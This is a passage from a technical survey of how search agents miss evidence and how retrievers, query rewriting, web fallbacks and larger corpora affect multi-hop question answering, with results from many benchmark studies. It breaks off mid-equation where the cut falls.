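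A strict filter can also exclude the passage the agent needs. Between 37% and 54% of Sieve's searches matched no page. When this happens, Sieve returns pages that meet some of the conditions or, if there are none, an ordinary BM25 ranking. Without this fallback, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell by 6.4 points.

### When the retriever still matters

How well direct file search works depends heavily on the agent, because without a ranked list it has to guess the exact strings that lead to the right file. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* includes its own version of the terminal method, run with Tongyi DeepResearch, a 30-billion-parameter model. On BrowseComp-Plus, it answered 22.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 34.7% for the same agent with BM25 and whole pages. When BM25 first narrowed the corpus to ten pages, the terminal agent answered 33.4% correctly. The terminal set-up differs in some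 details from Li and colleagues', but the weaker model is a likely reason for much of the gap.

Corpus size also matters. Li and colleagues added unrelated web pages to BrowseComp-Plus and tested the terminal agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 questions. When the corpus grew from about 100,000 to 200,000 documents, accuracy fell by 13.6 points and tool calls rose from 39 to 87 per question. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%, and 20 runs reached the tool-call limit.

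Corpus growth harms retrieval from an index much less. Chen and colleagues enlarged the same corpus to 9.8 million documents, nearly 100 times its original size. When they used the whole question as the query, the share of evidence documents in the dense retriever's top five fell only from 14.5% to 11.6%. BM25's share rose from 1.2% to 2.2%, probably because the larger corpus improved its estimates of which words are rare.

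The dense retriever's advantage nevertheless shrank. With Qwen3-32B, it led BM25 by 6.9 points of accuracy in the small corpus but by only 1.7 in the large one. Chen and colleagues conclude that corpus size doesn't change the ranking of the retrievers, which is true of their results. But they tested only two agents in the large corpus, and both averaged fewer than two searches per question, so the result is weak evidence about agents that search 20 times.

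The kind of text also affects which retriever does better. In the ITER experiments, BM25 beat LRAT by 5.3 points on InfoSeek-Eval and trailed it by 12.6 points on BrowseComp-Plus. InfoSeek-Eval's documents are Wikipedia text of at most 512 tokens, which suit BM25's usual settings better than long web pages do.

If each retriever wins on some queries, a system could choose the better one for each query. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested this for code search. BM25 beat a dense retriever on 24% of the queries in one data set and 21% in another, but none of the classifiers or language models tried could predict which ones. The choice of retriever also hardly affected a software agent that had to find the right files to edit. Across 96 tasks, its exact-match score varied by no more than about 0.04 between a terminal, a keyword index and a dense index. Scores varied much more between language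 models, from 0.03 to 0.30 on a subset of 30 tasks. Code may favour keyword search because programs refer to the same function by exactly the same name.

### The search tool during training

All the swaps so far change the retriever of an already trained agent. An agent that learns to search by reinforcement learning also adapts to the retriever it trains with. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) trained agents with different search tools. With a tool that returned random text, the agent soon learned not to search. With BM25, it gradually searched more. With a stronger dense retriever, it made a moderate number of searches, its training was more stable, and it ended up more accurate.

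Agents also adapt how they write queries to the retriever they are trained with. *When should I search more* (2026) reports that a model trained with BM25 tended to write one query listing all the relevant keywords. When the researchers switched retrievers after training, retrieval performance dropped significantly. A good retriever can therefore look worse than it is when swapped in, if the agent learned to write queries for a different one.

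The corpus a search tool uses can matter more than the training algorithm. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) found that the 2018 Wikipedia corpus lacked 295,331 of the supporting documents for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. As a result, no search could return all the required evidence for 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions.

These questions do harm mainly when the agent gets them right on some attempts and wrong on others. The training algorithm has the agent attempt each question several times and reinforces whatever it did in the better attempts, so the agent learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. An agent trained with the Search-R1 method, which rewards only a correct final answer, got 1,697 of the 3,321 questions right at least once, including 831 that it got right every time. On the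 other 866, it probably succeeded in many cases by guessing or remembering the answer, and training reinforced those attempts as if the searches had worked.

When Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to the training corpus, accuracy on the same tests rose by 2 to 6 points, more than the differences between the four training algorithms they compared. To check the cause, they removed the unanswerable questions and trained again on both corpora. The results then differed by at most about one point, so the unanswerable questions explain nearly all of the gap.

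Training on such questions could also teach an agent to answer from memory when its searches fail. This would fit the deletion experiments, in which Search-R1 almost never abstained. Zhao and colleagues measured only accuracy, so it remains untested whether an agent trained on a complete corpus would abstain more often.

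## Trials of better queries with the retriever held fixed

An agent can also find more of what it needs by changing its queries. Researchers test this by keeping the corpus and retriever fixed and changing only how the agent decides what to search for.

### Reasoning steps as queries

Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, used each step of a model's reasoning as the next query. Their method, IRCoT, first searches with the question. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, a program searches with that sentence, and the new paragraphs are added to the earlier ones before the model writes its next sentence. The cycle ends when the model writes "answer is" or after eight steps. The model then answers the question in a separate call, using up to 15 of the collected paragraphs.

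For example, one question asks in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. Searching with the question itself returns a page about the ride that doesn't name the country. Once the model has written that Mack Rides made the coaster, searching with that sentence can retrieve a passage about the company.

Khot and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single search that could return just as many paragraphs, using BM25 for both. With GPT-3, IRCoT raised recall by 11.3 points on HotpotQA, 22.6 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 12.5 on MuSiQue, and raised F1 by 7.1, 13.2 and 7.1. On a fourth data set, IIRC, recall rose by 21.2 points but F1 didn't improve. GPT-3 scored about as well on IIRC without retrieval, so it had probably learned many of the answers in training.

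Later tests with other models were less favourable. When Wei and colleagues ran IRCoT with GPT-4o-mini, it beat a single search on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA but did worse on MuSiQue, where 22.6% of its answers contained the reference answer, compared with 25.6% for the single search. *DetouR* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model with IRCoT's stopping rule answered after the first search on 94.3% of HotpotQA questions and 80.5% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions, so on those questions it never used its reasoning as a query. Making it search five more times raised exact match by 8.5 and 5.9 points respectively.

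### What a recovered passage proves

Wei and colleagues started with an agent that already searches in rounds and asked how often it misses a passage that its retriever could have returned. If a modified agent retrieves the passage with the same retriever and corpus, the original agent missed it only because it never issued the right query. If the modified agent also misses the passage, a better query might still have retrieved it.

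The argument holds for one passage at a time, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't apply to totals, because the two agents can fail on different questions. If failures with missing evidence fall from 100 to 60, the changed agent may have fixed 60 of the original failures and introduced 20 new ones. They therefore don't treat the reduction as a minimum for the number of failures caused by poor searching.

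Wei and colleagues also searched the small pooled corpora from the HippoRAG experiments, so a passage that could be retrieved there might not be retrieved in a search of all of Wikipedia.

### A register of open sub-questions

Their modified agent, ExecutionRAG, keeps a register, which is a checklist of the sub-questions that the answer depends on. Each entry has a status, a short note on the evidence so far and a list of supporting passages. The agent works as follows:

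1. A program searches with the question itself and collects five passages.
2. The model reads the question and these passages, then writes the register. It makes one entry active, meaning that the agent searches for it first, and leaves the others pending.
3. The agent searches for the active entry, guided by the original question and the entry's note.
4. Another call to the model reads the new passages and updates the entries they affect. It marks an entry resolved if the evidence settles it, or retired if the evidence contradicts it.
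5. The agent sees which entries have changed and turns to one that is still open.
6. When no entry is open, the agent answers. If it reaches 15 rounds or 128,000 tokens first, it has to give the best partial answer it can.

A program outside the model keeps each open entry on the list until the model explicitly retires it, and keeps every passage already recorded as support. It doesn't check whether the model was right to mark an entry resolved.

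The question about Eric Johnson's birthplace shows how retiring an entry can help. After the first search, the model treated Houston as the birthplace and wrote an entry for the date Houston became the capital of Texas. A later passage gave Austin as the capital, so the model retired the entry. The agent then searched for Johnson's birthplace, found that it was Austin, and correctly answered 1839.

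### Fewer misses, nearly as many errors

Wei and colleagues compared this agent with A-RAG, which uses the same model (GPT-4o-mini), search tools and corpora but has no register. They ran both on 1,000 MuSiQue questions with each of two dense retrievers, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. Each wrong answer received the first label in the table that applied to it.

| Label | MiniLM, no register | MiniLM, register | Qwen3, no register | Qwen3, register |
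|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contained the reference answer, but the judge marked it wrong | 81 | 91 | 80 | 78 |
| Abstained | 36 | 70 | 69 | 99 |
| Reasoning error | 52 | 138 | 45 | 121 |
| Missing evidence | 382 | 234 | 383 | 274 |
| All wrong answers | 551 | 533 | 577 | 572 |

With the register, wrong answers attributed to missing evidence fell by 148 and 109, but total wrong answers fell by only 18 and 5. Increases in reasoning errors (which include answers given too early) and abstentions made up most of the difference. The first total may have fallen by more than 18, because the table's figure of 533 comes from a separate pass over the results, and the 50.2% accuracy in the main results implies 498 wrong answers.

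The fall in missing evidence also depends partly on how the researchers classified wrong answers. When the register agent marks an entry resolved too early, the mistake leaves a record, and the researchers count a wrong answer that follows as a reasoning error even if a required passage is missing. The original agent leaves no such record, so they generally count its premature answers as missing evidence. Wei and colleagues note this difference and warn that they may have undercounted the original agent's premature answers.

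The tables don't show how many of the register agent's reasoning errors occurred with a passage missing. If all of them did, the counts of missing evidence would be 372 and 395, compared with 382 and 383 without the register. That is unlikely, because an agent that finds more evidence will also make more mistakes with complete evidence. But the true reductions could still be much smaller than 148 and 109.

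Missing evidence still accounted for a larger share of failures on longer chains. Without the register, it accounted for 61.8% of failures on two-hop questions and 80.7% on four-hop questions with MiniLM. With the register, the shares were 37.2% and 55.3%.

The effect on accuracy varied by data set and retriever. When a language model judged the answers, the register raised accuracy on MuSiQue by 5.3 points with MiniLM but by only 0.5 with Qwen3. On 2WikiMultihopQA, it raised accuracy by 14.5 points with MiniLM and 13.1 with Qwen3. The 14.5-point gain shrinks to 6.3 points when a program checks whether each answer contains the reference. The agent read about the same amount of text on 2WikiMultihopQA with and without the register, so extra reading doesn't explain the improvement there. On MuSiQue, the agent read 43% more text with the register and cost nearly twice as much per question.

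The extra first search and the initial list of sub-questions probably account for much of the gain, so keeping track of open sub-questions may not be the main reason for it. When the model wrote the register once and never updated it, accuracy on MuSiQue was 48.3%, about two-thirds of the way from the original agent's 44.9% to the full system's 50.2%. In the North Star run, the extra first search had already identified Douglass before the model wrote the register.

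### Rewriting flawed queries

The register affects which sub-question the agent pursues, but the agent can still word its query badly. In *QREF* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers examined 300 runs by WebSailor-32B, an open-weight search agent, on BrowseComp. WebSailor can send several queries at once, and these runs contained 1,992 such batches. GPT-4.1 checked each batch for three flaws:

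- It left out a distinguishing detail that the agent had already worked out.
- It was too vague to narrow the search.
- Several of its queries searched for the same thing in different words.

Each flaw appeared in more than 20% of the batches, and 47% had at least one. Three people labelled 100 batches and largely agreed with one another and with GPT-4.1's labels. The labels describe only how the agent wrote its queries, so a flawed batch could still have returned useful evidence.

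Of the 41 runs with no flawed batch, 11 ended in a correct answer, compared with 16 of the other 259. Run length partly explains this difference, because an agent that struggles with a hard question searches more often and so has more chances to write a bad batch. However, successful and failed runs already differed in the first round of searching, which run length can't explain.

To repair the queries, *QREF* adds a second model that rewrites each batch before the search engine receives it. This refiner has 8 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate rewrites by GPT-5.2 and then trained by reinforcement learning on real web searches. For each training step, the researchers listed the names that the agent needed to find and compared the results of the original and rewritten queries:

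reward = (1.0 × recovered + 0.1 × kept − 0.8 × lost − 0.2 × missed by both) / all names

The refiner therefore gets the largest reward for finding names that the agent's own queries missed, and a heavy penalty for losing names that those queries found. A separate filter removes search results that don't fit the query or the agent's current reasoning.

| WebSailor with | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH |
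|---|---|---|
| No change | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| Refiner only | 12.9% | 22.8% |
| Filter only | 13.5% | 15.2% |
| Refiner and filter | 17.6% | 25.3% |

Better queries alone added 2.1 points on BrowseComp (about 26 of 1,266 questions) and 3.8 on its Chinese counterpart (about 11 of 289). The refiner and filter together added 6.8 and 6.2 points. An example from the paper suggests why they work well together. The task was to name the club that a certain defender helped to coach in 2018. WebSailor's vague queries returned pages about Bristol City, and the agent answered with that club. The rewritten queries found a page about the right player, Djimi Traoré, but the agent still answered Bristol City until the filter removed the distracting pages.

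The refiner's quality also matters. An untrained version of the same 8-billion-parameter model lowered Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy on BrowseComp from 39.9% to 30.7%, even with the filter. The trained refiner instead raised it to 45.6%, and the agent made fewer than half as many searches.

### When one word changes the results

Even a reasonable query can miss a passage because of a single word. In *RE-Searcher*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2025) took queries from agents' runs, added a word, deleted one or replaced one with a synonym, and measured how similar the new search results were to the old ones. The similarity often fell below 0.6, where 1 means the same content. Different results can change the agent's next step, though they aren't necessarily worse.

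Agents word their queries differently from run to run, and their results vary too. Fu and colleagues had several agents answer the same 3,197 questions twice. GPT-4o was right in only one of its two runs on about 8% of the questions. Agents built on small Qwen2.5 models with little training in search got about as many questions right in only one run as in both. For such an agent, whether a passage counts as unasked can depend on chance.

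RE-Searcher tries to recover when a query returns poor results. It writes a goal with each search, such as a fact to find, and then judges whether the results met that goal. If they did not, it rewrites the query and searches again. In one run, the search returned a novel with the same title as the intended work. The agent noticed, changed one keyword and found the right page.

The agent had to learn to judge its results. During training, GPT-4o-mini checked each judgment, and the agent earned a small reward when the judgment was correct. Without this reward, its judgments were close to random. The reward raised exact match on three multi-hop data sets, by 6.2 points on 2WikiMultihopQA but only 1.4 on MuSiQue and 1.1 on HotpotQA.

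Fu and colleagues also altered the agent's first query and counted how many correct answers became wrong. RE-Searcher lost fewer correct answers than Search-R1, but the test doesn't fully separate the effect of the altered query from ordinary variation between runs. On 8.7% of questions, the 7-billion-parameter RE-Searcher was right in only one of two runs with the original query, so running it again would turn about 4% of all answers from right to wrong even without altering the query.

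### Repairing a run from the first faulty step

An agent that has failed doesn't have to start over. In *Doctor-RAG* (Jiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the failed run and first decides whether the retrieved documents were sufficient. If they weren't, and the answer isn't merely in the wrong format, the model diagnoses either a retriever error or a search error. In a retriever error, a well-formed query failed to return the relevant text. In a search error, faulty reasoning led the agent to issue a wrong or incomplete query.

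The system keeps everything before the first faulty step. For a retriever error, it rewrites the earlier queries and asks for more results per search. For a search error, it writes a new plan and continues the run from that point. If the documents were sufficient, it corrects the reasoning or the format of the answer without searching again.

With a ReAct agent built on Qwen3-8B, this method repaired 26.1% of failed runs across HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Running the agent again from the start repaired 15.7% and used about 50% more tokens. The repair rates were lower when evidence was missing, especially on MuSiQue:

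| Diagnosis, with a ReAct agent | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever error | 39.8% | 25.6% | 17.3% |
| Search error | 27.2% | 27.3% | 9.0% |

These figures overstate what the method would achieve in practice. Jiao and colleagues applied it only to answers they already knew didn't match the reference, so it couldn't make a correct answer wrong. Some repairs only reworded an answer to match the reference exactly.

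The diagnoses agreed with human labels only about 60% of the time. When Jiao and colleagues supplied the correct diagnosis and the location of the error, the system still had to find the missing passage, and its total gain in exact match with the ReAct agent grew by only 0.6 to 2.0 points, depending on the data set. This result offers limited support for their suggestion that better diagnosis is the most promising way to improve the system.

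### Following a link instead of repeating a query

An agent may not know the name it should search for, even when a page it has retrieved links to the right article. One question in *DetouR* asks where Nancy Lincoln's husband was buried. The first search returned Nancy Lincoln's page, which links to Thomas Lincoln, but the agent then searched for Joseph Hanks. For four agents on HotpotQA, 53% to 73% of the required pages they never retrieved were linked from a page in the top three of their own results.

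DetouR watches for a query that nearly repeats an earlier one. It compares their content words, leaving out common words such as "the", and computes

overlap = number of words in both queries / number of words in either query

If the overlap is at least 0.8, a small scoring model picks a linked page, and the system searches for the page's title and a few words from the question. This search replaces the repeated one, so the agent makes no extra calls.

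About a quarter of the agents' follow-up queries in *DetouR* were near-repeats, and these repeats returned almost no new required pages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues found at most 5% near-repeats, but they compared each query only with the one before it and tested larger models. Two of the four agents in *DetouR* also had to make five follow-up searches whether or not they needed them.

The complete system raised exact match by an average of 4.0 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 1.4 on HotpotQA. Following links alone added only 0.8 and 0.3 points. The other component alone added 2.5 and 0.8 points. It chooses which ten retrieved passages a separate model reads before answering, and favours passages connected by links to pages named in the question. Without it, newly found pages were often left out of the ten.

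The researchers also estimated the most that following links could add. For each near-repeat, an ideal selector chose between the original query and the five most promising links. With the better choice of passages already in place, perfect selection would have raised exact match by at most 3.1 points on 2WikiMultihopQA and 2.8 on HotpotQA. This limit applies only to replacing repeated queries with links. For most questions with a missing page, none of the links offered led to it. The model that wrote the answers was also weak. When it received just the required pages, its exact match was only 48.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57.3% on HotpotQA.

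### Is the retriever or the query at fault?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame missing evidence on the agents' queries, because recall of gold documents differed by nearly 27 points among six agents that shared one retriever. The retriever swaps on BrowseComp-Plus suggest that the retriever is to blame instead, because the same agents had higher recall with a dense retriever.

Both findings can be true because recall depends on the query and the retriever together, and each experiment measures the effect of the part it changes. The BrowseComp-Plus tests changed both. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5 raised recall by about 26 points with either retriever, and replacing BM25 with the dense retriever raised it by about 17 points with either agent.

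These numbers don't measure how much of the failure comes from the query and how much from the retriever, because they depend on which agents and retrievers the researchers chose to compare. In the study by Liu, Zhu and colleagues, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6 differed by only half a point of recall. If the researchers had tested just those two, the choice of agent would have seemed not to matter.

A better retriever can also leave less for better queries to fix. *DetouR* tests this on a small scale with Search-R1. On 2WikiMultihopQA, exact match was 34.1% with BM25. Adding DetouR raised it to 36.5%, and switching to a dense retriever instead raised it to 36.9%. Doing both gave 36.8%, no better than the switch alone, but on HotpotQA the two changes together did better than either one. The comparison favours the dense retriever because Search-R1 was trained with it.

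The same miss may be blamed on either the query or the retriever. Suppose a tool returns five passages and the required one ranks eighth. The agent could have received it with a better query, a better retriever or a longer list of results. Wei and colleagues would call the passage unasked if the agent could have issued that better query. Jiao and colleagues would call the same miss a retriever error if the agent's query was well formed. Their repair for such errors includes rewriting the query, so some of the errors they fixed may have been unasked passages under Wei and colleagues' definition.

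Some searches seem to depend more on the retriever. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find earlier papers that could inspire a new research project. The retriever's top 100 results contained 70% of the target papers, and the agents found almost none of the rest. In one case, a follow-up search recovered a paper from outside the top 100, so better queries can sometimes help. The other papers may also have been reachable, but the agents' rephrased searches rarely found them. A paper that inspires new work may share little vocabulary with it, and there may be no bridge entity to search for next.

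Even when a good query leads the retriever to the right passage, the search tool may not show that passage to the agent. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) traced a tool that filters and reranks its results, then extracts a few passages for the agent. On BrowseComp-Plus, 42.7% of the passages that supported the answer or a clue reached the final set of candidates but never reached the agent. Later searches recovered only a minority of the passages that the tool had first left out.

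## Trials of adding sources when the corpus lacks the answer

If the corpus lacks a required passage, no query or ranking can return it, so the agent needs another source. Researchers have tried the model's own memory, web search and a larger corpus.

### How a corpus comes to lack the answer

A corpus commonly lacks the answer because it dates from a different time than the benchmark. HotpotQA's corpus dates from 2017, and many agents still search the Wikipedia copy from December 2018. Editors also rename, rewrite and delete articles, so a corpus can be too new for a benchmark as well as too old. Mismatched dates may be one reason the 2018 corpus lacked evidence for so many of Zhao and colleagues' training questions.

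Benchmark labels also go out of date. Yao and colleagues describe a HotpotQA question about the size of a hotel that had grown since researchers built the data set. Their ReAct agent searched live Wikipedia and found the current figure, which did not match the old label. Old labels can therefore hide the benefit of a newer corpus.

Other gaps exist because the builders left out parts of articles. HotpotQA's corpus keeps only each article's opening paragraphs, and the 2018 corpus omits tables and lists, so neither contains facts that appear only in the parts it omits.

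Some pages are hard to collect. In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) tried to fetch the pages that Google Search returned, but many addresses led to errors, CAPTCHAs or blocked access. They also note that web crawls miss many useful PDFs, such as lecture notes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, PDFs from the search results raised a small model's accuracy from 29.9% to 34.6%, while ordinary web pages raised it only to 31.9%.

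### Falling back on memory

When the 2022 ReAct agent had not answered after seven steps, it fell back on a majority vote among answers generated from the model's memory. This fallback raised exact match on HotpotQA from 27.4% to 35.1%.

Triggering the fallback at the step limit carries little risk, because the agent rarely succeeded late in a run. Only 0.84% of its correct HotpotQA runs took seven steps. An unanswered question scores zero, so the fallback could hardly lower the score. The 7.7-point gain means that at least 7.7% of the questions went to the fallback. If the vote was as accurate on those questions as on the whole set (33.4%), about 23% of all questions went to it.

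But running out of steps doesn't reliably show that a passage is missing. The agent was searching live Wikipedia, so many of these runs probably failed because it got stuck in a loop or chose a bad page title. And an agent that takes a wrong answer from an irrelevant passage stops before it runs out of steps, so it never reaches the fallback.

Yao and colleagues also tried the reverse order. The model first answered several times from memory, and the agent searched only if no answer came up at least half the time. This scored slightly lower on HotpotQA, at 34.2%, but higher on the fact-checking set FEVER, at 64.6% compared with 62.0%. Because only disagreement among the remembered answers triggers a search, the agent never looks up a fact that the model consistently gets wrong.

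Models differ widely in how well they answer from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without search on 3,869 benchmark questions, and DeepSeek scored 36.65% exact match while Qwen3-32B scored 18.58%. The paper attributes DeepSeek's score to overlap between its training data and the benchmarks. If that is right, memory will help less with a user's new question than it does in these tests. Memory is unreliable even on public benchmarks. When Chandradevan and colleagues deleted the required articles, Claude Opus 5.5 gave somewhat more wrong answers than right ones.

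A model's memory can supply facts that date from after an old corpus snapshot but before the model's training cutoff, and nothing later. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports using search for fast-changing facts. It also reports that a smaller model with search did much better on short factual questions than a larger model without it.

Some developers rule out this fallback because they want every answer to have a source. The evaluation prompt in *RAGShaper* (2026) instructs the agent to report that the information is missing if it finds nothing relevant after more than five attempts.

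### Falling back on web search

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, used a checker to decide when to search the web. Their method, Corrective RAG, is an addition to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system typically searches once with the question and gives the results to a language model. It works as follows:

1. A retriever returns about ten documents from the local corpus.
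2. The checker, a model with 0.77 billion parameters, scores how relevant each document is to the question, from −1 to 1.
3. If at least one document scores above an upper threshold, the system keeps the local results. It splits them into short strips and discards the irrelevant ones.
4. If every document scores below a lower threshold, the system discards them all. ChatGPT turns the question into keywords, a commercial search engine returns web pages, and the system filters their text in the same way.
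5. In all other cases, the system combines the filtered local and web text.

For PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people, places and works, the thresholds were 0.59 and −0.99. The lower threshold means the system discards the local documents only when the checker rates every one of them as almost certainly useless.

The table shows accuracy on PopQA with LLaMA2-7B and with a version of it that other researchers had trained to use retrieved text.

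| System | LLaMA2-7B | Trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, local corpus | 50.5% | 52.8% |
| Ordinary RAG, web results always added | 52.2% | 53.8% |
| Corrective RAG | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| Corrective RAG without filtering the local documents | 49.8% | 54.2% |

Always adding web results gained only 1.7 and 1.0 points. Corrective RAG gained 4.4 and 7.0 points, but it lost most or all of that when Yan and colleagues stopped filtering the local documents. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from removing irrelevant text rather than from finding missing passages. The researchers do not report how many questions had no answer in the local corpus.

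In *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Yalavarthi (2026) rebuilt the system with a different language model and replaced Google with Wikipedia's search service. Before adding that fallback, Yalavarthi sorted the 1,385 PopQA questions by the checker's verdict.

| Checker's verdict | Questions | Accuracy without a fallback |
|---|---|---|
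| Relevant document found | 754 | 78.1% |
| Unsure | 379 | 19.3% |
| All documents irrelevant | 252 | 36.1% |

About 165 wrong answers, roughly a quarter of all the errors, came from questions where the checker had accepted a document. A fallback cannot fix these errors because it never starts. For example, the checker usually accepted a document for the 40 questions about religion, but the system answered only 5% of them correctly. Yalavarthi suggests that the passages covered the right topic without containing the answer.

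In an analysis of nine examples, the checker's scores depended mainly on whether the names in the question also appeared in the document, which may explain why this happens. A page about the right person would pass such a test even if it never mentioned that person's religion.

When the checker rejected every document, the model answered from memory. In these cases it correctly answered 73% of questions that asked for a country and 55% that asked for a sport, but none that asked for an author, composer or director. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, since a name can hint at a country and there are few sports to choose from.

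Adding the Wikipedia fallback lowered overall accuracy from 54.4% to 53.2%. On the questions where the checker was unsure, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 23.0%, or about 14 more correct answers. The system must have lost about 30 correct answers on the other questions, which Yalavarthi does not explain. These figures come from a single run, so some of the change may be due to chance.

The threshold also determines how much extra searching a fallback adds. The system in *Beyond Component Strength* (2025) searches the web whenever the best local score is below 0.6. It did so for 40% to 42% of queries with a corpus of only 57 documents.

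### Agents that can search both

An agent can also decide for itself when to search the web. In *HierSearch*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to search a local corpus, another to search the web, and a planner that can call either or both. All three use a 7-billion-parameter model. The table shows exact-match scores on 400 questions from each data set.

| Available sources | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
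|---|---|---|---|
| Local corpus and web | 53.0% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| Local corpus only | 47.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| Web only | 29.8% | 33.3% | 36.0% |

The web adds little here because the local corpus was nearly complete. Tan and colleagues built it from passages related to the test questions, plus distractors. On Natural Questions, the local results contained the answer for 94.25% of questions, the web results for 81.25%, and both sets for 77.75%. So only 3.5% of questions had an answer in the web results but not in the local ones.

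Sending every query to both sources did not reliably help either. R1-Searcher, an agent trained with a local corpus, gained 2.0 points on MuSiQue but lost 0.5 on HotpotQA. The researchers also estimate that a web search takes 2.3 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds for a local one.

An agent may neglect the web even when it is available. When Tan and colleagues trained a single agent with all the search tools, its web results contained the answer for only 23.5% of the questions in Natural Questions. They suggest that training rewarded the agent for using the source that was easier to search.

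For questions with an absent passage, the share that a fallback can fix is roughly

share fixed = t × f × a

where t is the chance that the fallback starts, f is the chance that the new source returns the answer, and a is the chance that the model then answers correctly. The best realistic detector in the deletion experiments caught 71% of unanswerable HotpotQA questions. Combining that with the web agent's 81% and the planner's 63% accuracy when the web results contained the answer gives 0.71 × 0.81 × 0.63, or 36%. The three numbers come from different tests, so this is only a rough guide, but nearly two-thirds of such questions would still go unanswered or get a wrong answer.

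### Enlarging the corpus

If the extra documents are added to the corpus itself, every search covers them, so the system needs no trigger for consulting another source. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built MassiveDS, a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens. About 83% of it is general web text, and the rest includes books, scientific papers, code and Wikipedia. They searched once per question and gave LLaMA-2 7B the top three passages.

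| Corpus | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 26.6% |
| 2018 Wikipedia | 72.6% | 34.6% |
| MassiveDS | 77.0% | 34.6% |

The larger corpus, MassiveDS, helped with trivia questions but not with Natural Questions. Shao and colleagues point out that annotators took the answers to Natural Questions from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, so the smaller corpus was already the right source for them. The extra text did no harm, even though MassiveDS is hundreds of times larger.

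The benefit of adding documents levels off as a corpus grows. *Less LLM, More Documents* (Ning, Kong and colleagues, 2025) started with 22 million web documents and added more in equal steps, up to 264 million. On Natural Questions, a 14-billion-parameter model's exact match rose from 32.5% to 37.1% with four times as many documents, but only to 37.7% with twelve times as many. The retrieved text contained the answer more often, while the model's success in using such text stayed about the same. This is consistent with the larger corpus supplying missing passages, although some of the added documents may have stated facts already in the corpus in a form that was easier to retrieve.

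A larger corpus also needs more memory. MassiveDS needs more than 12 terabytes to be searched quickly on one machine. Lyu and colleagues built a smaller corpus, CompactDS, by filtering web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion and adding sources such as textbooks and academic papers. CompactDS holds 380 billion words and needs 456 gigabytes of memory. Its search first compares compressed vectors in memory, then reranks the best candidates using full vectors stored on disk.

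On a group of exam-style benchmarks, a small model averaged 48.3% without retrieval, 49.0% with the 2018 Wikipedia and 54.1% with CompactDS. It averaged 51.3% with passages from Google Search, but the researchers filtered these more strictly to remove copies of the test questions, which may have put Google at a disadvantage.

They also compared CompactDS with Search-o1, an agent that searches the web repeatedly. With the same model, QwQ 32B, a single search of CompactDS scored 63.1% on 198 GPQA questions and Search-o1 scored 63.6%, a difference of one question. The model scored 58.1% without retrieval. A broad corpus can do as well as an agent with web access on some questions, but GPQA tests scientific reasoning more than the ability to connect a chain of facts.

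### What the extra documents cost

Most documents in an enlarged corpus are irrelevant to any given question, and some will outrank the relevant ones. Researchers have measured this effect by adding general web pages to BrowseComp-Plus without changing its questions or evidence. *Dr-DCI* (2026), *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* (2026) and *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) test agents that use an index to narrow the corpus before examining documents closely.

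| Test | Growth of corpus | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| *Dr-DCI* | 100 times | 80% / 70% |
| *A New Role for Relevance*, RISE-BM25 | 10 times | 77% / 69% |
| *A New Role for Relevance*, its own best system | 10 times | 84% / 79% |
| *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, RISE-BM25 with GPT-5.4 mini | 10 times | 77% / 81% |
| *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* | 8 times | 70–74% at every size |
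| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3-32B with a dense retriever | about 100 times | 10.4% / 7.1% |

RISE-BM25, which uses BM25 to select a set of files for the agent to search, had opposite results in its two tests. *A New Role for Relevance* attributes the drop in its test to the length of the added articles, which creates more accidental word matches. *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search* suggests that the gain in its test came from BM25's better estimates of which words are rare, or from added pages that were relevant but unlabelled. At least two of the tests in the table used only 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

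Adding documents hurts performance much more for agents that search all the files directly, such as the terminal agent of Li and colleagues, and the size of the drop also depends on the model. *MExAS* (2026) tests agents on finding every document that meets a condition. As its collection grew from 100 documents to about 10,000, Claude Opus 5.5's recall fell only from 84.2% to 81.2%, while recall fell more for agents built on OpenAI's Codex.

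The BrowseComp-Plus tests measure only the cost of enlargement, because the original corpus already contained the evidence for every question. Whether enlargement pays depends on how many questions the original corpus can't answer. Suppose it costs 8 points on questions that were already answerable, as in the worse RISE-BM25 result, and adds 50 points on the others. If q is the share of questions with absent evidence, the two effects cancel out when

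50 × q = 8 × (1 − q)

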